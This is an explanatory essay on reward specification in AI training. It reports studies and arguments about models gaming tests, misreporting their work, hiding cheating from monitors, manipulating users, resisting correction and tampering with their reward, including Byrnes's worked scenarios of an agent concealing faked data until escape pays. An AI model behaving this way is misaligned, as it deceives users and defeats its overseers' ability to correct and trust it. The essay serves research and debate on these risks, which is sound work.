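Lean can check whether a formal statement has been proved, but not whether it is the statement people meant. To say that there are infinitely many primes, a mathematician can write that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n. If the translation into Lean leaves out "greater than n", the statement has a trivial proof, because p can always be 2. Lean would correctly accept that proof, and the agent would get a high reward without having shown that there are infinitely many primes.

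The checker also needs protection. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets people leave part of a proof unfinished. Hubert and colleagues' system rejects any tactic that uses it, and Lean's core verifies the whole finished proof.

Program tests leave a wider gap because they check only some possible inputs. Suppose a model has to write a program that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 1900, 2023 and 2024. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400.

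| Program's rule for a leap year | Passes the three tests | Correct for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | No | Yes |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Yes | No |
| The year is 2024 | Yes | No |
| The full rule | Yes | Yes |

The last three programs get the same reward, although one contains an honest mistake and another copies the tests. Adding a test for 2000 would catch both, but a program that listed 2000 and 2024 would still pass. A model that can see a finite set of tests can always pass them by listing the expected answers. A proof could cover every year, but if the formal specification left out the exception for years divisible by 400, only wrong programs would have a valid proof.

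Tests can also reject correct programs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes building training tasks from changes that programmers had made to real software. Each task's tests had to fail before the change and pass after it, but some still required a misspelled output because the original programmers had misspelled it, and others checked something that the instructions did not mention. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the model could not read.

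Alibaba's Qwen team built an AI judge to remove badly specified tasks. The judge was much better at telling whether an instruction was clear than whether the tests matched it. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. Bad specifications were much more common among tasks that a model never solved, so a low score does not always mean that a task is hard.

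### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Gaming is difficult to count because cheating and correct solutions both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. In the one-off version, one test expects the wrong result, such as 5 from a function that should return 4. In the conflicting version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers tell the model to follow the instructions over the tests and to stop if it finds an error, so it can pass only by breaking the rules.

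They made 349 such tasks from real software projects and 103 from short programming problems, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off software tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems. Models cannot succeed honestly on these tasks, so the rates do not show how often they cheat in ordinary work.

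Sometimes the models edited the tests, though the researchers had forbidden this, or recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Other methods were more inventive. GPT-5 once defined a type of object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted its calls and gave a different answer on the second one.

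The instructions made a large difference, as did giving the model a way out:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate | o3's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From loose instructions to strict ones | Short problems, conflicting tests | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% |
| Adding an option to stop and call for a human | Software projects, conflicting tests | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks and prevented edits, but they could still cheat in other ways. Zhong and colleagues also used two language models as monitors to detect the cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of it in the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent in the software projects.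 In one case, a monitor accepted a model's explanation that it had kept an outdated setting for compatibility, although the task was to stop relying on that setting.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a loophole in each of 89 realistic coding tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses it. This method does not rely on a judge or require impossible tasks, but it can only count the use of planted loopholes.

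Models have also cheated on tasks that nobody designed as traps. Zhong and colleagues recount that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported increasingly sophisticated cheating by OpenAI's o3 and other frontier models in 2025. One model tricked the scoring by altering the function that reads the time. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant repeated one of METR's tests, in which the task is to find a faster way of training a model. o3 cheated in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly that it had to do the training and could not copy a finished model made no difference. When the participant added that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. The sample is tiny and a language model judged the runs, but o3 seems to have responded more to the threat than to the clarification.

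In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Whether the training causes it

These studies show that models trained with verifiable rewards game their tests, but not that the training caused this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of models. In each pair, one model was produced by training the other with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The paper uses eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model working in customer service could avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating form to angry customers. In another, the model had to summarise a missing article, and an automatic test checked only the summary's format.

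The trained model gamed its task more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The increase from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 was 56 percent. On average across the pairs, gaming rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, as one would expect if the models had learned it from programming tests.

Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to find the loophole. It is also unclear whether the models had been rewarded for cheating during training or had picked up a more general habit of pursuing high scores. Giving models more time to reason slightly raised the average rate of cheating, but lowered it in at least one setting for every model.

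### When a model learns to cheat

Learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to exploit the company's coding environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this spread to other behavior using Llama 3.3, an openly available model, and 103 coding problems with incorrect tests.

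As in the Anthropic study, the model received hints about how to cheat, such as by ending the program before any test ran or listing the expected answers. By the end of the runs in which it learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then tested it on scenarios unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it could invent evidence against a human colleague to get the company to expand the model's own trading programme. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

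The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting, leaves the reward unchanged but adds an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the behaviour no longer seems to spread to other situations. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be a rule-breaker only when it goes against the model's instructions. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with inoculation prompting scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

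It is uncertain how widely this works. Jose and Stastny cite another reproduction of the Anthropic study that found no measurable benefit. They also tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One document retold the story of the boat going round in circles as the origin of a successful safety method. After this training, the model's answers favoured reward hacking, even when it was challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

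*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether the cheating itself persists. Two smaller models solved arithmetic puzzles and could alter the file that checked their answers. When an instruction in training encouraged them to use this loophole, they did so nearly every time. When the researchers removed the instruction, the cheating almost disappeared. This is a good result if developers control what the model reads later. But a model that has learned to cheat when it seems to be allowed might cheat again if someone else gives it that impression.

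### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how easily an agent can get that impression from other agents. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents tasks from ImpossibleBench and an explicit rule against cheating. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' submitted programs, usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

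The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
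| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that programs are accepted if they pass the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for a team with an empty file, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence only described how the check worked, and the instructions still prohibited cheating.

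Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and the experiments support both. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why accepted cheats spread more than identical ones with other labels. Some agents cited the acceptance in their reasoning. A teammate's program also shows how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats.

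The effect varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is not enough to establish which developer's models are more honest.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent.

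Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 20 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before any cheat is accepted.

The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared, and in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These experiments involved no training, and Vaid leaves open whether the cheating would become permanent if a developer used accepted programs as training data.

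### Whether better checks close the gap

Better checks clearly reduce gaming, but *The Verification Horizon* argues that the gap between the reward and what people want then moves somewhere less visible instead of closing, and that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. A check has to be practical to run millions of times, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit, and the Qwen Team thinks existing checks meet at most two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a little of what people want. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but there are not enough of them.

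The team's own training illustrates the argument. It had removed later versions of the software from each task, since they could reveal the solution, and cut off internet access where the task did not need it. It then reviewed what the model did in its attempts:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
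| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The model still tried the shortcuts that the team had anticipated, but they no longer correlated with success. The shortcuts that did correlate with success involved looking for a solution elsewhere. These are only correlations, and models may be more likely to tamper with the scoring when a task is hard. Still, they fit the view that closing one shortcut makes the remaining ones more important.

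The team then added a monitor that tracked how the model reached its solutions. The monitor and the filter for badly specified tasks together reduced the share of benchmark problems that the model solved by gaming from 28.57 to 0.56 percent. The share it solved properly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

This is the best evidence here that developers must reduce gaming to gain capability. Every time a cheat earns the reward, training reinforces the cheat instead of the skill the task was meant to teach. Customers also want programs that work, so a model that has only learned to satisfy tests is a worse product. On this view, developers will fix the problem for commercial reasons, whether or not they care about safety. Zhong and colleagues' results give this view some support, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7. But across all the models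 they tested, stronger ones generally cheated more.

The commercial incentive works only once somebody has separated real solutions from false ones. If the Qwen Team's two figures are shares of the same problems, the total that the model appeared to solve fell from 68.79 to 61.09 percent, and a developer who looked only at that total would have concluded that the remedy had made the model worse. A cheat that the monitor missed would presumably still count as a real solution.

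Using a monitor in training can also make cheating harder to detect. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment in which researchers monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and included the result in the model's reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Penalising only a model's final actions has had a similar effect. The model then looks more honest by the available measure, so the developer has less reason to keep looking for the problem.

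Mathematics is the most favourable case because a proof checker verifies the proof, so people only have to get the statement right, and a short statement is easier to read than a long proof. Most software has no complete formal specification, and writing one requires decisions about what the program should do in situations its users have never considered. The Qwen Team has tried using reactions from users for some of its other coding tasks, because users know what they wanted.

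## Measured outcomes selected with the user's guidance

A computer can't check whether someone has become fitter the way it can check a proof, but it can read their heart rate, sleep and steps from a watch. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes training agents on measurements like these. It calls such rewards grounded because they depend on what an action led to, not on somebody's opinion of the action. A second part of the system would choose which measurements to reward, based on what the user asks for and how satisfied they are with the results.

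Users help select the measured outcomes so that they can direct the agent towards whatever they want. An agent that maximised one fixed signal might become very capable, as the reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts, but its users could not direct it in this way.

### Tasting the cake

Developers often train language models on people's ratings. A person reads an answer and scores it, or picks the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, because the rater decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert might approve a health assistant's advice, for example, without finding out whether it improved anyone's health.

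Their main objection is that prejudgement limits the agent to what the rater already appreciates. Suppose an assistant proposes two cake recipes. An experienced baker reads them and gives the traditional one 8 out of 10 and the strange one 3. The people who eat the cakes give them 6 and 9. An assistant trained on the baker's scores will learn to propose the traditional cake and never discover that the strange one is better.

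A grounded reward can come from a person, as long as that person reports a consequence. The people who eat the cake do this when they say how it tasted. Silver and Sutton give two similar examples, in which users report how tired they are after exercise or how much a headache hurts.

They extend the argument to reasoning. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing ideas against the world. An agent that learns only from human writing cannot test its ideas this way, however sophisticated it is.

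This argument is good when consequences arrive quickly and do little harm. But an agent that learns only from consequences can discover that a recipe is poisonous only after somebody eats the cake, whereas a baker could notice the poison by reading the recipe. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents should learn a model of the world and use it to predict results before acting, such as how joining a gym would affect a user's heart rate. That would help to the extent that the model correctly predicts the results of actions nobody has tried.

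### Signals for different goals

Silver and Sutton list more than twenty kinds of quantity that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, crop yields, energy consumption, hunger and "likes". They match some of them to goals:

| Goal | Possible reward |
|---|---|
| Better health | Resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity |
| Learning a language | Exam results |
| Less global warming | Measured carbon dioxide levels |
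| A stronger material | Tensile strength or Young's modulus, from a simulator |

Every entry in the right-hand column is a proxy, and the last row shows how easily a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Young's modulus measures a material's stiffness, not its strength. Glass is much stiffer than nylon, but it would make a poor climbing rope. The measurement also comes from a simulator, so it is only as accurate as the simulator's physics.

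The thermometer, the exam board or the watch produces a number, but a person or another program still has to choose which number to increase. In the proposal, a neural network makes that choice.

### "Improve my fitness"

The network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single reward. If the user types "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be their Spanish exam results.

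Silver and Sutton give no numbers, so suppose the network starts with this daily reward:

r = 0.5 × (steps in thousands) + 1 × (hours of sleep) − 0.2 × (resting heart rate − 60).

The agent can recommend either long runs before dawn or lunchtime walks with a regular bedtime. The last two columns show the reward for each plan before and after a correction.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | First reward | Corrected reward |
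|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before dawn | 18,000 | 6 hours | 64 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Lunchtime walks | 9,000 | 8 hours | 66 | 11.3 | 16.6 |

With the first reward, the agent learns to recommend running. After a week, the user reports being exhausted and rates the agent 3 out of 10. The network then lowers the weight on steps from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 2. Walking now earns more reward than running, so the agent recommends walking instead, and the user's rating rises to 8.

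The system is therefore solving one problem inside another:

- At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward under the current weights w.
- At the upper level, the network looks for the weights whose resulting policy gets the best feedback from the user.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. It has the same structure as the search for reward functions that Singh and colleagues studied, with the user's satisfaction in place of the fitness function. It is useful because one rating a week can guide an agent that learns from thousands of measurements between ratings.

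The correction in the example was easy because the user mentioned being exhausted. A rating of 3 out of 10 alone would not have shown which weight was wrong. If the network had responded by raising the weight on heart rate, it would have favoured running even more.

It is also unclear what should happen when a user's satisfaction conflicts with their stated goal. Someone who asked to get fitter might give 9 out of 10 to an agent that told them to rest. The upper level would then adjust the weights until the agent recommended resting, which would satisfy the user without making them fitter.

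### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

Silver and Sutton accept that their approach increases some risks. Agents that act on their own for months give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. But Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits in learning from experience.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, for example when hardware breaks or a pandemic starts. It could also notice that its behaviour is worrying or upsetting people and stop, which the researchers consider perhaps even more important.

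Another benefit is that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. Silver and Sutton argue that, with a paperclip maximiser, the network would change the reward as people became concerned about the growing number of paperclips, before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they see somebody gaming the system.

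They also expect the physical world to slow things down. Even if an AI designs a drug, the trials take time, and such delays may limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

They say that, as with the goals people set for one another, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a Google DeepMind podcast, Silver described a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and which changes its combination of signals as soon as people show distress. But he said "we're not there yet", that he did not want to claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

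### A tracker on a paint shaker

Steven Byrnes, who had earlier criticised the reward-is-enough hypothesis, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents, but thinks nobody knows how to give them a safe reward.

He begins with the individual signals. If the reward counts the steps a wearable tracker registers, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it measures sleep, the agent could drug the user. A more forceful agent could threaten to kill the user unless they exercise, and prevent them from switching it off.

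In the fitness example, suppose the agent shakes the tracker for half the day and sedates the user for the other half. The tracker records 60,000 steps, 12 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 60. The agent earns 42 under the first reward and 36 under the corrected one, far more than it would with either honest plan.

No choice of weights fixes this. The faked day has more steps, more sleep and a lower heart rate than both honest plans, so it scores highest under any weights that reward those things. Capping the reward at 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep would not help either, because the agent could fake exactly those figures.

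Byrnes makes the same point about the two-level scheme in general. He imagines a network that chooses 100 coefficients for 100 real-world signals, guided by a "good" button and a "bad" button, and calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, choosing cleverly among them does not help.

User feedback protects the user only as long as the agent cannot control it. Suppose the network adds the user's rating to the corrected reward, with a weight of 5. The walking plan, rated 8 out of 10, now earns 16.6 + 5 × 8 = 56.6. If the sedated user objects to being drugged and gives the agent a 1, the faked day earns only 36 + 5 × 1 = 41, so the walking plan scores higher and Silver and Sutton's approach works as intended. But if the agent can get a rating of 10 by threatening or deceiving the user, the faked day earns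 36 + 5 × 10 = 86. Byrnes argues that signs of happiness and distress have the same weakness, because an agent could produce them by manipulating people.

The cheating is less obvious in his Spanish example. An agent with five years to help someone learn Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, in case the money was useful. It could then hire tutors, fund research into teaching, or bribe whoever runs the exam.

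Byrnes challenges Silver to write down a reward for human well-being and promises to show how an agent could game it. This challenge does not prove that every possible reward is unsafe. The network that Silver and Sutton describe could be much more flexible than a weighted sum, and might learn to recognise a shaken tracker. Byrnes answers that the agent would still game the reward by moving on to a trick that the network does not recognise.

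Byrnes's argument also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only send text messages cannot drug anybody, though it might still learn to talk its user into generous ratings. Byrnes is concerned with agents that can run companies and do original science, the kind Silver and Sutton hope to build.

### When correction stops working

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works now. Developers train an agent and see what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. For example, they could fix the CoastRunners boat by rewarding it for passing points along the course. He expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems.

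He thinks it will fail once agents can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its developers to change its reward can try to avoid the change by hiding what it is doing or copying itself to other computers.

The fitness agent shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose it plans 100 days ahead using the corrected reward, and the user will switch it off if they discover any faking. If the agent does nothing to hide the faking, the user will discover it in five days.

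| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for 100 days | 1,660 |
| Open faking, ended after 5 days | 180 |
| Successfully hidden faking for 100 days | 3,600 |

The threat of correction makes open faking a bad plan, but hidden faking is still the best one. Suppose also that a failed attempt to hide the faking earns the same 180. At a 40 percent chance of success, hiding is worth 1,548 on average, so the agent does better by being honest. At 50 percent it is worth 1,890, and the agent should start faking. The reward function is the same in both cases, and a developer who had watched the agent give honest advice at 40 percent would have had no reason to expect faking.

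Early attempts at deception might fail and serve as a warning. Byrnes worries that developers would train the agent until the visible deception stopped, then carry on as if they had solved the problem.

Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that people notice the problem while they can still change the reward. They seem likely to notice in time if the agent doesn't anticipate their reaction. But the ability to work around broken hardware, which Silver and Sutton count as a safety benefit, is similar to the ability to work around an off switch.

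### Ice cream and indifference

Byrnes argues that today's language models, which mostly treat their users kindly, are a misleading guide to how future agents will treat users, because the two kinds of system learn from people in different ways.

Byrnes gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want some. Most people are also somewhat inclined to do what others do, especially people they admire. Byrnes attributes this to social drives that are part of the human brain's reward function. An agent rewarded only for steps and exam results has no such drives. It could learn a lot about what people feel, as a hunter does about an animal, without caring about those feelings.

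Language models avoid this because their first stage of training turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that learns to predict kind replies will also write them, whether or not it has desires. Byrnes therefore treats a language model's kindness as some evidence of good behaviour, with caveats, and expects that evidence to weaken as reinforcement learning shapes more of what models do.

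He concludes that an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe would cooperate only while cooperation benefited it. Nobody has built such a system, and he states this prediction with more confidence than his argument supports. But it seems to be up to the designers to explain what would make such an agent care about people, and their proposal offers only the user's feedback.

### MONA and the cost of short horizons

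If the danger comes from long-term plans, one remedy is to stop rewarding them. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked, published a method for this called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. If the fitness agent asks on Monday for permission to adjust the tracker's settings, and from Tuesday uses it to inflate the readings, the resulting rewards reinforce Monday's request. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good step towards the longer-term goal. The inflated readings no longer reinforce the request, so the agent learns to ask for permission only if the overseer thinks it should have it.

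The same rule blocks good plans that the overseer does not understand. An athlete may need an easy month before a hard one, and the benefit might show up only in the third month. An agent trained in the ordinary way could learn this from the results. Under MONA, it would learn to recommend the easy month only if the overseer already expected it to help. MONA thus relies on human prejudgement, which grounded rewards were supposed to replace.

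Byrnes points out that the MONA researchers and Silver and Sutton use strikingly similar language to describe agents with effective strategies that people do not understand. Silver and Sutton want such strategies because they make agents more capable, while the MONA researchers want to avoid them because they make agents harder to oversee. Byrnes thinks both are right. He considers MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks this is bad news.

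This drawback may be acceptable for many uses. A coding assistant that takes only steps its overseer can follow would still be useful. The drawback is greatest in areas such as scientific discovery, where Silver and Sutton most want agents to go beyond what people know.

### Replies to Byrnes

Sutton replied on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said of threatening AIs that "they don't even exist yet", and asked whether the danger is in the machines or is something people project onto them because the machines are unfamiliar. Byrnes responds that Sutton is willing to predict how future agents will learn by reasoning about their algorithms, and could reason about their motives in the same way. That seems right, although it does not show that Byrnes's own predictions are correct.

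Readers of Byrnes's post raised more specific objections. One argued that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build very capable agents. If a million AIs doing research learned to write papers that looked good but whose ideas did not work, progress would stall until someone found a reward they could not game. The methods that fixed this might also help give agents safe goals.

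Byrnes replied that developers could avoid the problem with a reward button. Someone tells an agent to make a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks that nothing is wrong, and only then presses the button. Such an agent would gain nothing from work that merely looked good. It would be very profitable until it became capable enough to seize the button. He conceded that this would not work for AI safety research, where people often cannot tell a correct argument from a convincing one.

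The commenter answered that an agent able to earn a billion dollars could probably already seize the button, so getting a year of honest work out of it would be a sign of progress on safety. Byrnes agreed that it would be encouraging if an agent could seize the button and chose not to, but he was describing an agent that could not reach it.

Another reader thought that ordinary feedback would prevent Byrnes's more extreme examples. Early in training, an agent is too weak to force anyone to praise it, so any attempt would earn a bad rating and teach it not to try. Byrnes compared this to predicting that a chess program that has learned to avoid losing its queen could never discover a queen sacrifice. Strong learners do discover such exceptions, but AlphaZero could practise sacrificing its queen over millions of games, while an agent could hardly practise coercing its users without somebody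 noticing. The comparison works best for an agent that can foresee the result of coercion without trying it, or can practise in a simulation.

A third reader suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might say the sketch is incomplete, but researchers will have time to improve it before agents can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one, though he thinks one probably exists because some people are both very capable and kind.

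### What the reward can depend on

Byrnes has since tried to turn this disagreement into a research programme. In December 2025, he called Silver and Sutton's treatment of rewards "cursory and flawed", but added that most researchers in the field do not propose anything at all. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The reward function is a tiny part of the code but has an enormous effect. For example, swapping AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing would train it to lose very effectively.

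He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. A designer may intend to punish lies, but the reward function can respond only to detected lies, so in practice it punishes getting caught. The same problem arises with the fitness agent's hidden faking and with any reward based on measured outcomes, since faking that the measurement misses goes unpenalised.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, such as the agent's actions or the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that such rewards produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. By this definition, the steps, the exam results and the user's ratings are behaviourist, but curiosity is not, because it depends on the agent's own predictions.

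Byrnes believes that the human brain's social rewards also depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, someone may feel bad about a lie that nobody will discover. His *Reward Function Design*, a companion to the December post, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce something other than a ruthless pursuit of power. He has hypotheses about how these instincts work but says the hypotheses need much more evidence from neuroscience.

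An equivalent for machines would have to examine the agent's thoughts and reward or penalise them. A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton warned that an agent might learn to think in ways the examination missed, and Byrnes agreed that this needs attention. In the experiment Vaid recounts, penalising signs of cheating in a language model's written reasoning had a similar effect. Examining a network's internal activity might be harder to evade than reading its words, but the agent would still be under pressure to evade it.

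Byrnes sees some merit in the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme. He accepts that a good reward function may have settings that people can find only by trial and error, just as people's own drives vary in strength and cause trouble at either extreme. But he thinks nobody has yet found a family of reward functions in which at least some members are safe. If somebody did, user feedback might be a reasonable way to choose among them.

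### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each since founded a company to build agents that learn from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, and that by September it had recruited six more people as cofounders, including four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

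*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, describes a plan to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without imitating people or first learning from their writing. It would learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". This explains where its experience would come from, but not what would make one consequence better than another. Whoever builds the world will presumably have to decide that, as Bailey did when he chose whether coins would nourish the Ents or poison them.

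This plan is also the kind that Byrnes worries about most. Without training on human writing, the agent would not pick up the habits of kindness that he thinks language models get from pretraining.

Silver told WIRED that simulation will help with safety (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, 2026). He expects to watch how agents treat one another, including agents less intelligent than themselves, and "see what kind of behavior emerges". This is a sensible precaution, since an agent that mistreats weaker ones in a simulation should not get access to anything else. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, since even the digital organisms in Avida, which could not plan, evolved to behave differently during Ofria's test.

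Learning in simulation also weakens the natural brake that Silver and Sutton described, because simulated trials can run much faster than real ones.

Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that both had been working at Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company. In the long term, Sutton and Javed want to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* connects the company to Sutton's argument in June that generative AI can imitate but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs.

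An agent that evaluates its own outputs needs a standard for judging them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a long 2026 interview, the two founders explain how an agent should keep its knowledge up to date and form its own concepts, but not where its reward would come from. Sutton has said elsewhere that he wants a system that can learn from any single reward number, which leaves someone else to choose the number. The founders also say little about risk in the interview. When an interviewer asked whether success would make humans irrelevant, Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all", and said that the world would become more exciting and interesting for people.

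In the same interview, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it is full of other minds. They think agents should learn from the real world and build their own simulations, which they can correct when something unexpected happens. This bears on Silver's safety plan because, if they are right, a simulation built by people will leave out many of the situations an agent later meets, so the agent's good behaviour in the simulation is weaker evidence of how it would treat people outside.

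## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

Training does not guarantee that an agent will try to maximise the signal its designers choose, although much of the dispute over grounded rewards assumes it will. Training adjusts a policy until it earns a lot of reward in the situations that come up. A policy can do that while pursuing the outcome that the signal measures, the signal itself, or something that happened to accompany both. These policies could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

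### A box and a camera

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published a thought experiment that deliberately leaves out the specification problem. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as a reward. As The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains, the agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so its experience fits two models of where reward comes from.

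The agent can find out which model is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, so it will discard the box model.

Whether this test is worth making depends on how plausible the camera model seems and how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.6, and the agent gives the camera model a probability of q. If that model is right, holding up the paper earns 1 per step from then on. If the box model is right, the agent earns nothing during the one step it spends on the test, then goes back to work. Over T steps, making the test changes its expected total reward by

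0.4qT − 0.6(1 − q),

which is positive when T is greater than 1.5(1 − q)/q.

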